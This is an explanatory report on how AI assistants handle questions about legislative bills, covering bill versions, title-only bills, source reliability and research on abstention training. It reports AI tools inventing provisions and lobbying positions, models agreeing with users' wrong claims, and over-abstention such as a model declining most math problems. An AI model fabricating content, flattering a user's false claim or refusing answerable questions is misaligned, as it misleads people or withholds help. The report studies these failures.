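The fourth step matters even when only one bill has the name. In January 2026 a House committee approved the Stop Insider Trading Act, which restricts stock trading by members of Congress. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* notes that it would still let them sell stock and buy mutual funds, commodity futures and cryptocurrencies. Later that year, according to First Branch Forecast, Republican leaders added their voter ID bill to the act before the House passed it. A reader could not learn from the title or the January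 text that the version the House passed also dealt with voting.

The reverse problem is that a bill folded into another one "essentially disappears" for users of Congress.gov, according to the newsletter. Someone who looks up the voter ID proposal by its own name might conclude that it had stalled, as might someone looking for the food allergy bill inside the milk act. When a bill seems to have died but the user has heard that it passed, the assistant should check whether another bill now contains it.

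*NitiBench+* describes a case in which reading the wrong version of a law reversed a model's answer. An insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund. The court refused in 2014 because the law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them the next year. The model agreed with the court when it was given the old text, but decided for the sister when it was given the new one.

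To measure this effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models two versions of the correct sections, the text in force on the date of the case and the current text. Where an amendment had changed the rule at issue, using the current text lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points. Where it had changed only the wording, scores did not fall. Where the legislature had repealed a section, leaving no current text, scores fell by an average of 0.79 points. In the cases with a changed rule, the match between the models' citations and the court's fell by only 0.04, so a reader who checked only the section numbers would have missed most of the decline.

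The researchers conclude that developers should build the date filter into the search system rather than the prompt. For bills, a tool could label every text it returns with its version and date, so that the model doesn't treat an introduced bill as an enacted one.

Some named proposals don't have a number yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) was circulating in June 2026 with a title, numbered sections and a table of contents, much like a bill. An assistant should describe such a draft as what its writers were considering, since the version a member later introduces may differ.

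### Which sources to rely on

For what a bill would do, the order of preference is fairly clear.

| Source | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official text of the right version | What the bill would change | Often hard to follow without the statute it amends |
| 2. CRS summary | A neutral outline | May describe an earlier version, and many bills have none |
| 3. Committee report | Purpose and explanation of each section | Covers the committee's version and may argue for it |
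| 4. Independent tracking site | Finding the number and the history | Often copies an official summary and its age |
| 5. News report | Recent events and disputes | Usually covers only a few provisions |
| 6. Press release from a sponsor or opponent | What supporters or critics say | Selects and argues |

A sponsor's press release is last because it can repeat the title's claim without adding evidence. If the sponsor of the imaginary Safer Ferries Act announces that the bill "will make ferries safer", an assistant shouldn't treat that as confirmation of the title, because the same office probably chose the title and wrote the release. News stories that quote the release and tracking sites that link to it add no evidence either. A release is still useful if it gives a bill number or a specific provision, which the assistant can then look for in the text.

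Official websites can be partisan too. The majority party's staff run a congressional committee's website, as First Branch Forecast points out, and the minority has a separate site. After one House hearing in 2026, all the clips on the committee's YouTube channel showed questions from the Republican chair. Anyone who relied on them would have missed the senior Democrat's part.

CRS summaries are more neutral, but First Branch Forecast reports that twelve analysts write them and that thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. The newsletter also criticizes CRS for sometimes waiting until the Government Publishing Office (GPO) has published a document that a committee has already posted, which can add hours to weeks of delay. A text on the House's own document site may therefore be the best available source for a bill about to reach the floor, even though it ranks below the final published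 version.

The ranking assumes that a person wrote each document, which is no longer certain. In June 2026, an amendment summary that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office had sent to the House Rules Committee turned out to contain the phrase "Claude responded", as FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reported. Luna said that most staff use AI. The summary may have been accurate, but an assistant that cited it as an official account would have been relying partly on another chatbot.

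### The GovInfo connection

An assistant may also have trouble reaching the official record. On June 16, 2026, automated traffic from AI tools grew so heavy that Congress.gov began to crash, and the Library of Congress added a check that visitors are human. Traffic then fell by 98 percent. At a hearing covered by First Branch Forecast, an official said the check was necessary to keep the site running. The check may also have stopped assistants trying to read a bill for someone. Developers can use a separate data service, which Congress.gov has offered since 2022.

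On January 22, 2026, GPO announced a public preview of a GovInfo server built specifically for AI tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to request information from outside systems. Anthropic created the standard in 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot also support it. Through the server, an assistant can get official documents and the data that describe them without navigating a website. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* says that every model making the same request will receive the same response.

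A pilot on other federal data suggests how much a direct connection can help. Government fellows asked chatbots for figures from a federal spending database and a set of local health statistics. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* reports that the chatbots' accuracy was 0 percent on the spending data and 2.1 percent on the health statistics, and rose to 95 percent across both with MCP connections. In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for the share of adults in one Massachusetts county who sleep too little, tried to reach the dataset, and stopped without an answer. With the connection, it found the figure immediately.

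Each of those questions had a single number as its answer. To answer a question about a bill, the assistant has to choose the right document and explain it, so the improvement for legislation could well be smaller. A Census Bureau official who works on such connections called them "one of many answers".

The GovInfo connection has several limits of its own:

- It offers only basic search and retrieval. It was still a preview in July 2026, according to GPO's *Developer Hub*.
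- Users have to set it up themselves, as the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) explains. The parent who types a question about school milk into a chatbot probably hasn't done so, unless the chatbot's developer has built it in.
- GovInfo is a collection of federal documents, so it is no help with New York's SAFE Act or a bill at Westminster.
- GPO has no control over how well a model interprets the documents it receives.

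Developers can download the record in bulk from GPO's site, which has bill text and summaries from 2013 onward and bill status from 2003 onward. An assistant that relied on these files alone could find every version of the whole milk bill but would have no text for any of Kolbe's rounding bills.

### Errors with the text in hand

An assistant that has found the right text can still describe it badly. CRS, for example, tested whether AI could help with its backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee on June 25, 2026, that the agency had tried six models on about 1,000 bills. Staff reviewed some 3,000 of the resulting summaries, and FedScoop reports that less than 3 percent met the agency's standards.

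To pass, a summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective enough for CRS to publish, so the figure is not a rate of confabulation. An accurate summary could fail because it left out an important section or used the sponsor's adjectives. If 42 percent of summaries met each of the four requirements, and the requirements were independent, only about 3 percent would meet all four (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03). The requirements are surely not independent, and CRS has not published separate results for each, so the share of summaries with false statements could be anywhere from modest to very high.

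Donfried explained that a CRS summary has to describe how a bill would change existing law, as well as what the bill contains. A model that received only the bill would often have lacked the existing law it needed for the comparison. It is unclear whether the models received that law too, because CRS has disclosed little about its method. First Branch Forecast reports that the agency used the free versions of popular products.

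The models were probably old by the time of the hearing. FedScoop describes the testing as lasting two years, but Donfried's written testimony places it in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. An earlier FedScoop story, *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*, reports that the agency's interim director was already discussing five models for the purpose. Current systems might do much better, and CRS plans to test five of them, including ChatGPT and Claude, in fiscal 2027. Quoting the 3 percent figure as a measure of what AI can do now would be a mistake.

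In the exchange published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried told members that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" for analysis and advised them to come to CRS first. She was also asking for $1.6 million a year for AI staff and better models, which gave her reason to stress the value of her analysts and the weakness of the free tools. In the meantime, CRS hopes to use AI for smaller parts of the work, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor.

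More recent models also make mistakes when given the right text. When *NitiBench+* supplied the sections that the court had relied on, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers, and the open-weight models in 39 to 79 percent. Applying a statute to a dispute is harder than saying what it provides, so models probably make fewer errors when they only describe a bill. An assistant can make any errors easier to catch by giving the section number for each provision it describes and linking to the version it read.

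## What to say when the text is missing, incomplete or out of date

An assistant can search carefully for a bill and still have no text to describe. It may have missed the right page, or the official printer may not have finished processing the bill. Sometimes legislators have not yet put anything in the bill. An assistant that replies "I don't have details on that" in all these cases leaves the user unsure whether to look elsewhere, wait a week or stop looking.

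### Washington State's blank tax bill

On April 10, 2019, Representative Gael Tarleton introduced House Bill 2167 in the Washington State Legislature. Its title was "An act relating to tax revenue; and creating a new section". The new section read, in full, "The legislature intends to enact legislation concerning tax revenue." HB 2167 was a title-only bill, meaning one that is formally before a legislature while its operative text is blank or unpublished. Reading the whole bill would have told you nothing that wasn't in the title. According to the Washington Bankers Association's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, even a state tax official told colleagues that day that it was "anyone's guess" what the bill would include.

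On April 26, two days before the session ended, a House committee replaced the sentence with the bill's contents, an extra 1.2 percent tax on the gross income of banks and other financial institutions whose corporate groups made at least $1 billion a year in net income. This raised their rate from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. The committee held its only hearing the same day. Trent House, who spoke for the bankers, said he had heard about the tax about three and a half hours earlier. "We don't know exactly what this bill does or who it applies to," he testified, as quoted in the Washington Policy Center's *2019 bank tax increase ruled unconstitutional*. The House debated the bill at 2:40 the next morning, the Senate passed it by 25 votes to 24 on April 28, and the governor signed it in May.

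Washington's legislators introduced 26 title-only bills in that session, and only four became law. WSAC, an association of the state's counties, explains that both parties keep such bills ready in case the final budget negotiations require changes to the law. The whole text of its example of a typical blank bill is one sentence giving the short title, "shall be known as the Washington Finance Act".

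The practice also helps legislators get around a deadline. The state constitution bars either house from considering a bill introduced in the last ten days of a regular session, unless two-thirds of all its members agree. A bill first introduced on April 26 would have needed 66 votes in the House and 33 in the Senate, but HB 2167 passed with 53 and 25.

Two bankers' associations sued in November 2019. Their lawyer, former state attorney general Rob McKenna, argued that the deadline exists so people affected by a bill can learn about it in time. In MyNorthwest's *‘Title-only’ bills face landmark court challenge in Washington*, he asked whether "an empty shell that says it's a bill" can count as one. The practice was old and open, but he said in Crosscut's *State lawmakers often rush major legislation* (2019) that this didn't make it constitutional.

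The state replied that courts should not investigate how a legislature passed a bill. Under the "enrolled bill doctrine", judges accept the final signed copy as conclusive, which keeps the branches of government separate and lets people rely on statutes. The bankers answered that this would let the legislature ignore the constitution's rules on procedure. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the trial judge sided with the state on this point in February 2020. In *King County Superior Court dismisses Title Only bill challenge*, Mercier complains that the majority party declined to give a hearing to bills that would restrict the practice.

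The bankers had also argued that the tax discriminated against out-of-state banks. They won on that claim at trial but lost in the state Supreme Court in September 2021. Justice Madsen wrote in *Washington Bankers Association v. State of Washington* that HB 2167 had followed the standard legislative process, although quickly. In a footnote, the court declined to reopen the dispute over the blank text. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether an empty bill meets the ten-day deadline, and an assistant shouldn't say that the court approved title-only bills.

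Between April 10 and April 26, the accurate answer to "What does HB 2167 do?" was "nothing yet." The sponsor may already have had a bank tax in mind, but a search of the bill would not have found it. Someone who guessed from the title that the bill would raise a tax would have been right, but the title fits a tax cut equally well.

Even the finished text didn't show who would pay the tax. Officials estimated that about twenty institutions would, and the bankers claimed in their complaint that none of the taxpayers would be based in Washington. In the first three months, 153 institutions paid, three of them based in the state. An assistant with the text could have stated the rate and the $1 billion threshold as facts, but the number of banks affected only as a forecast.

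### Unprinted bills at Westminster

Presentation bills, which any member of the UK House of Commons may introduce, routinely have no published text. The member doesn't need to get the bill printed and often doesn't, according to *What is a Presentation Bill?* (2019), a guide from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. The bill must have a short title and a long title. Neither may contain a political slogan (Hansard Society, 2022), which makes them easier to trust, as with Scottish titles.

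The UK Parliament's record of the *Ministers (Tax Residency Status and Trusts) Bill*, from the 2021–22 session, has a title but lists zero items under "Papers". The title shows that the bill concerned ministers' tax residence and use of trusts, but not whether ministers would have had to disclose these arrangements, give them up or do something else. The bill is no longer active, because the session ended in 2022 and private members' bills don't carry over to the next one. An assistant could easily think it is still active, because the record marks it as neither withdrawn nor defeated.

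The text of a bill that does move forward may be published very late. Hansard (1994), the official report of debates, records a motion on private members' bills by Tony Newton, then Leader of the House. Under the motion, a bill that had not been printed by the end of the sitting day before its second reading, the first debate on its principles, would lose its date for that debate and not get another until it was printed. According to the Hansard Society's guide, a bill must still be printed to get past second reading. Someone who asks about a bill months before the debate may therefore be asking before anyone outside the member's office can read it.

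Most of these bills never become law. According to *Private Members Bills Procedure* (2015), only 4 of the 27 public bills that became law in the 2008–09 session were private members' bills of any kind. But in 2019 two presentation bills became law and limited the government's freedom to take the UK out of the European Union without an agreement. One of them, Hilary Benn's European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 6) Bill, became the European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 2) Act, so a search for the act under the bill's number would have failed.

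### Publication delays in Congress

Bills in the US Congress normally have a text from the day a member introduces them, but the public can't always read it that day. According to *A Trove of Information*, a 2021 Library of Congress post about Congress.gov, House bills usually appear on the site a day or two after introduction, or later when a bill is very long or there are many to prepare. Senate bills usually take at least five business days, because the site doesn't post them until the Government Publishing Office has printed them.

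Most people probably ask about a bill in the week after it is introduced, before its text is published, since sponsors tend to announce a bill when they introduce it. The assistant can then find a press release, several news stories and an official record with a number and a sponsor, but not the text. It can still check the websites of the relevant committees, which sometimes post the text early. If the text isn't there, the assistant can tell the user roughly when to try again.

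### Three reasons for having no text

| Situation | Evidence the assistant needs | What it can tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| No text exists | An official copy without operative provisions | The bill is blank as of a given date, and legislators may fill it later |
| Text not yet published | An official record of the bill with no text attached | Nobody can read it on the official site yet, and when it is likely to appear |
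| The assistant could not find it | A search without results, or a page that failed to load | Where the assistant looked, and what details would help it look again |

"No text exists" is the strongest of these claims, and an assistant can rarely make it. It can do so for HB 2167 because anyone could open the official copy and see one empty sentence. A count of zero papers isn't enough to support the claim for the British bill on ministers' taxes, because it shows only that Parliament published nothing, and the member may still have had a complete draft.

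A failed search is weak evidence about whether a bill's text is public. The website may have blocked the assistant, as Congress.gov's check for human visitors can, or the user may have the name slightly wrong. The assistant may also have had the right page in its results and ignored it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested this on about 25 difficult research questions with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, by putting a page containing the answer at the top of each agent's first search results. The agents opened a source with the decisive facts in only 36 to 46 percent of attempts. An assistant that overlooks the text this way and then says "There is no public text," rather than "I could not find it," makes a false statement about the legislature.

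### How models respond to insufficient evidence

An assistant with a press release and a tracking page may not have the documents it needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says a set of documents gives sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. The documents fall short if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if they fit several answers and give no way to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Similarly, a page about "the Common Cents Act" that gives no bill number doesn't establish which bill it describes.

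Documents can be sufficient in this sense and still be wrong. Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency this way because a working system has no answer key to check against. But the January 2025 text of the whole milk bill would then count as sufficient for the question "What does the milk act do?", even though Congress later changed the bill. For legislation, an assistant also needs to check whether the document is the version the user is asking about.

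Joren and colleagues tested several models on general knowledge questions, with and without documents. Documents made the answers more accurate overall, but they also made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6 percent with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, and for GPT-4o from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of that fall is expected, because the documents contained many of the answers. But when the documents were insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The researchers suspect that having any material makes a model more confident. An assistant that has read a sponsor's press release might therefore be more likely to invent a provision than one that has read nothing.

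These models date from 2024. Pagadala and colleagues' results from November 2026 suggest that the problem now varies widely between models. In a part of their study without search tools, they gave four open-weight models passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. Averaged over several versions of the conversation, Gemma 4 31B abstained 57.8 percent of the time, Qwen3.5 41.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 31.9 percent. Nemotron abstained 0.6 percent of the time and gave a definite answer in nearly every other case.

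Earlier messages in the conversation also affected whether the models abstained. The researchers collected each model's own wrong answers and put them back into the conversation in different ways. In one version, the assistant had already said "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. This lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss's by 6.7 points, compared with a conversation without the earlier answer. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions without the earlier answer. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of them, repeated the wrong answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31.

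In another version, the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, barely changed for Gemma and stayed near zero for Nemotron. Pagadala and colleagues point out that the user's insistence may not have caused the rise, because the user asked for confirmation and a reply of "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining. The two versions also differed in both speaker and wording, so the results don't show which made the difference.

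Refusing to confirm a claim is right only when the evidence for it is missing. When the passages contained the answer, the insistent user lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9 to 82.4 percent, partly because it abstained more. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 40.3 percent, mostly because it agreed with the user.

None of these questions concerned bills, but similar conversations about bills are easy to imagine. Suppose an assistant tells a user from memory that the Safer Ferries Act, the imaginary bill from earlier, requires inspections every six months. The user asks for a source, and the assistant searches but finds nothing. Its earlier sentence is now the most specific statement about the act in the conversation, and the assistant may treat it as evidence. The assistant should withdraw the claim explicitly by saying, "I said earlier that the act requires inspections. I had no text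 to support that."

### Old and invented content in Politico's reports

In 2025 the news company Politico offered paying subscribers Report Builder, a tool it developed with Capitol AI. The tool wrote policy reports from Politico's own journalism, a large and mostly reliable collection of documents. Politico's staff tested it with questions about two lobbying groups that don't exist. Tani (2025) reported in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* that the tool said the Basket Weavers Guild was worried about a House proposal on data privacy, and added a numbered citation. It also said the League of Left-Handed Plumbers was supporting the No Tax on Tips Act because plumbers often receive tips.

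The No Tax on Tips Act was a real bill, and the tool described it in some detail, inventing only the lobbying. A subscriber who checked the description of the bill against another source would have found that much of it was accurate, and might then have believed the rest. The documents could not have been enough to answer the question, since no article could explain what a fictional guild wanted.

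Another report was out of date. It said that "with the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", Republicans in Indiana were considering a special session on abortion. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe* in June 2022, almost three years before the tool's launch. According to Talking Biz News, Politico's union alleged that the tool described *Roe* as still being law. The sentence about Indiana does imply that. It probably came from an article that was accurate in spring 2022. A date would have kept it accurate, as in "In spring 2022, before the Court overturned *Roe*, Indiana Republicans were considering a special session."

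Politico said that the tool was a work in progress and that subscribers were "thrilled" with early results. Its managers compared the tool to a search engine for Politico's articles, and its product team corrected the *Roe* error. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an arbitrator found Politico had broken its contract with the union by launching the tool without notice, bargaining or human oversight. The company will shut the tool down, according to another union, NABET-CWA, in *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*. The ruling concerned a labor contract. Nobody has published a count of how often the reports were wrong, and the examples come from staff who were looking for failures.

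Washington's bank tax could easily produce the same error. The Washington Policy Center's page is headlined "2019 bank tax increase ruled unconstitutional", which was correct after the trial, but the state's Supreme Court later reversed that ruling. An assistant that found only this page might tell a bank that it does not owe the tax. The 2.7 percent rate in the early coverage also needs checking, because in 2020 the legislature raised the base rate from 1.5 to 1.75 percent for larger businesses, with some exceptions. An assistant would need the current statute to say what a bank pays in total.

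### One question, five answers

Suppose the Safer Ferries Act is now a bill in Washington State, where a bill can be blank, and today is March 10. A user asks, "What does the Safer Ferries Act do?" The table gives a suitable answer for each set of evidence the assistant might have. The bill's name, number, sponsor and contents are all invented.

| What the assistant has | Answer |
|---|---|
| Full current text | "The Safer Ferries Act (SB 9001) would pay for new lifeboats on the state's older ferries (section 2) and require crews to hold a monthly evacuation drill (section 3). That is the version the Senate passed on March 3. As of today, March 10, the House has not voted on it." |
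| Superseded text | "I can only open the version Senator Vale introduced on January 14, which would require a monthly evacuation drill on state ferries. The Senate passed a different version on March 3. I haven't seen it, so the drill may have changed and there may be new provisions." |
| Title and sponsor only | "I found the bill in a list from January 14, with its name and its sponsor, Senator Vale. The name suggests that it deals with ferry safety. I haven't seen the text, so I don't know what it would change, and I don't know what has happened to it since." |
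| Officially blank text | "Nothing yet. As of March 10, the only section of SB 9001 gives the bill its name. Legislators can add provisions later, sometimes within days of a vote, so check the official page again if the bill gets a hearing." |
| No record found | "I searched the Washington State Legislature's site for this session and found no bill with that name. It may have another name, be from another state, or be too new to appear. Do you have a bill number, or a link to where you saw it?" |

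With the full text, the assistant states the provisions with their section numbers and doesn't need to label anything as inference. It leaves out the sponsor's prediction that ferries will become safer. The March 3 date identifies the version, and the March 10 date lets someone reading the answer in April see that the House may have voted since.

The second answer is about the January version, so it is true even if the Senate removed the drills. It would be misleading without the sentence on the March vote, because the user would take an undated provision as current. The assistant knows from the bill's history that the Senate passed a new version, and it doesn't guess what changed. If it didn't know whether a newer version existed, it would have to say that it didn't know.

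Only the third answer includes an inference from the bill's name. It labels this as an inference and limits it to the bill's subject. The list's date matters because a bill can change a lot in eight weeks.

The assistant has read the whole text of the blank bill, so it can say with confidence that the bill contains nothing. "I don't know what it does" would be too weak, because it suggests that somebody else could look up the answer. The assistant doesn't add that the bill will probably improve ferry safety, because the user asked what the bill does and had already given its name. It does mention how quickly provisions can appear, because HB 2167 went from blank to passed in two days.

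When the assistant finds no record of a bill, it doesn't even infer the subject from the title. Saying "It appears to deal with ferry safety" would imply that the bill exists, and the only evidence for that is the user's question. The assistant also doesn't say that there is no such bill. It says where it looked, so a user who meant a bill in Congress can see why the search failed.

### When a partial answer beats declining

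Three of these answers are partial or close to it, and an assistant with a strict rule against answering from insufficient evidence would give none of them. Such a rule would also block some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right on 35 to 62 percent of questions even when the documents were insufficient. They think the models mostly knew the answer already, though some questions were easy to guess and in other cases the documents filled a gap in what the model knew. They also tested a system that combined the model's confidence with whether the documents were sufficient, and abstained when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers, among the questions the models answered, by up to 10 percent.

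A partial answer about legislation is mainly useful when it repeats something the assistant has read. It is probably less useful for obscure bills, whose details models seldom retain.

An assistant can confirm from one page of a bill that a provision is in that version, but it needs the complete text to confirm that a provision is absent. For example, a parent whose child drinks soy milk might ask whether the milk act covers nondairy drinks. An assistant with the January 2025 text could say that it found no such provision in the bill as introduced, but a plain "no" would be false, because Congress added one later.

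Missing definitions cause similar trouble. Washington's bank tax applies to "specified financial institutions", which a separate provision defines as members of groups with at least $1 billion in net income. Suppose the accountant of a small local bank asks whether the bank owes the tax, and the assistant has only the sentence imposing it, not the definition. The assistant could say that the law adds a 1.2 percent tax for "specified financial institutions" and that the answer depends on a definition it hasn't seen, so the accountant knows which provision to look for. Answering "Yes, the law taxes financial institutions" would be wrong, and declining to answer would withhold useful information.

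Declining is better when the part the assistant knows would push the user toward a particular action and the missing part could change what the user should do. A ferry captain might ask whether crews must start monthly drills when the assistant has only the January version of the Safer Ferries Act. Describing the drills in detail could lead the captain to plan for a duty that the Senate had already removed. The assistant should say that it can't tell whether drills are required from an old version of a bill that hasn't become law, and link to the page where the current version should be.

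## Training models to leave gaps unfilled

A developer can instruct an assistant not to fill gaps, but most training encourages a model to fill them because it rewards answering and not holding back. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to change this. None of them worked on legislation, but their results suggest how a developer could train a model to handle a bill it knows only by title.

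### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about bills, and each knows the answers to 60. One says "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses, getting 4 right and inventing 36 answers. A grader that counts only right answers gives the guesser 64 and the more honest model 60. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, saying "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. They checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes invented details. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that fails to find the bill can still gain by guessing.

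Tests shape models partly because developers compare models by their scores, and partly because some test material is also used for training. GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, is used for both. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning on GSM8K gives zero to any reply without the right number. Declining to answer therefore scores no higher than a wrong answer.

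Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers the developer supplies, causes a second problem. Suppose one answer correctly explains that the Price Rounding Act of 1989 would have limited pennies as legal tender to 25 cents, and the model has never learned this. It may learn the fact, but it also gets practice in responding to an unfamiliar title with specific provisions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers and tested it without documents on four sets of factual questions. Wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 75.2 percent, right answers fell from 32.1 to 24.8 percent, and the model stopped abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on new facts first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A developer who fine-tuned a model on thousands of bill summaries to teach it legislation might make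 it invent provisions more often.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

An early remedy was to test what the model knew before fine-tuning it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) put every training question to the model and compared its answers with the correct ones. They added "I am sure" to the example answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. In a variant that needs no answer key, they asked the model each question ten times and treated the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as uncertain.

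The researchers tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their main measure is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions from subjects it had trained on, the largest model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on one set of questions from unfamiliar subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1).

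The format of the training examples is a drawback for legislation, because when the model had been wrong, the example still gives the full correct answer before adding "I am unsure". A model trained this way on bills would practice stating their provisions before expressing any doubt about them.

Wei and colleagues tried a stricter version. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was right, they made "I don't know" the entire example answer. The resulting model abstained too often. On GSM8K, which was not part of its training, it abstained on 91.3 percent of the problems and solved 2.4 percent, while the original model solved 83.0 percent. One likely reason is that the same short reply was correct for many different questions, which makes it easy to learn as an all-purpose answer.

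### Giving wrong answers a lower score than abstentions

TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, gives a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If five attempts are wrong, one is right and two are abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces abstaining. If five are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5, so training discourages abstaining. Abstention therefore becomes more common on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the only scores were 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, an abstention would score the same as an invented answer.

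The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning, stricter version | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two scores | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL, three scores | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

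A model trained with TruthRL misses some right answers that one guessing more often would give. On CRAG, training with three scores instead of two lowers the share of right answers by less than 4 percentage points. On a harder set, whose questions require several linked facts, right answers fell from 26.1 to 15.0 percent, but wrong ones fell from 73.7 to 15.9 percent. That is probably a good trade-off for questions about what the law requires.

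Rewarding abstention directly worked less well. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions 0.5 points instead of 0, wrong answers on CRAG fell by another 3.6 percentage points, but right answers fell by 6.1. Under the threshold rule, TruthRL's standard scores make answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50 percent confident, which suits casual questions but is too lenient for claims about legal duties.

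### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence along with each answer, and rewarded it for both:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.1 confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

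If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by stating its confidence accurately and, because p² grows with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term of the reward, a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

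The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two it depended on. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On six other kinds of question, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a model trained this way on general knowledge could still be badly overconfident about bills.

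Staying silent also never scores better on average than guessing. An answer with a one in ten chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 points, while silence earns zero, so the model will still say that the imaginary Safer Ferries Act requires inspections every six months and state 10 percent confidence. The developer would need another rule to keep such guesses out of the reply.

A single confidence figure also can't capture both whether an answer is right and whether the question can be answered at all. For example, "How often does the Safer Ferries Act require inspections?" has no right answer if the act doesn't require any. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* finds that judging these two things requires different signals inside the model, in all five models it tested, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters.

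### Whether reasoning makes abstention worse

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that this training makes models worse at noticing gaps in a question, although writing out the working might be expected to help. They collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details, or answers that had changed since the models were trained. They made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems.

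Reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The decline appeared even in math and science, the main subjects of their training. Some models invented the missing details, while others expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting one model reason for longer made it more accurate on ordinary problems, but it was no better at abstaining and sometimes worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

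The 24 percent figure rests on only two pairs of models, as Ravikumar notes. Later work supports the direction of the finding more than its size. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All the models were warned in the prompt that information might be missing. The gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was larger in the reasoning versions. Part of that gap could reflect better answers, but every reasoning model also abstained less reliably than people who took the same kind of test.

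The effect may be weaker in the strongest models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked models about videos of rooms. With reasoning turned on, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 21.7 percent of unanswerable questions, down from 31.3 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 43.1 percent, down from 44.1 percent. Ravikumar also writes that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so the finding is well supported for open models of moderate size but unsettled for the assistants most people use.

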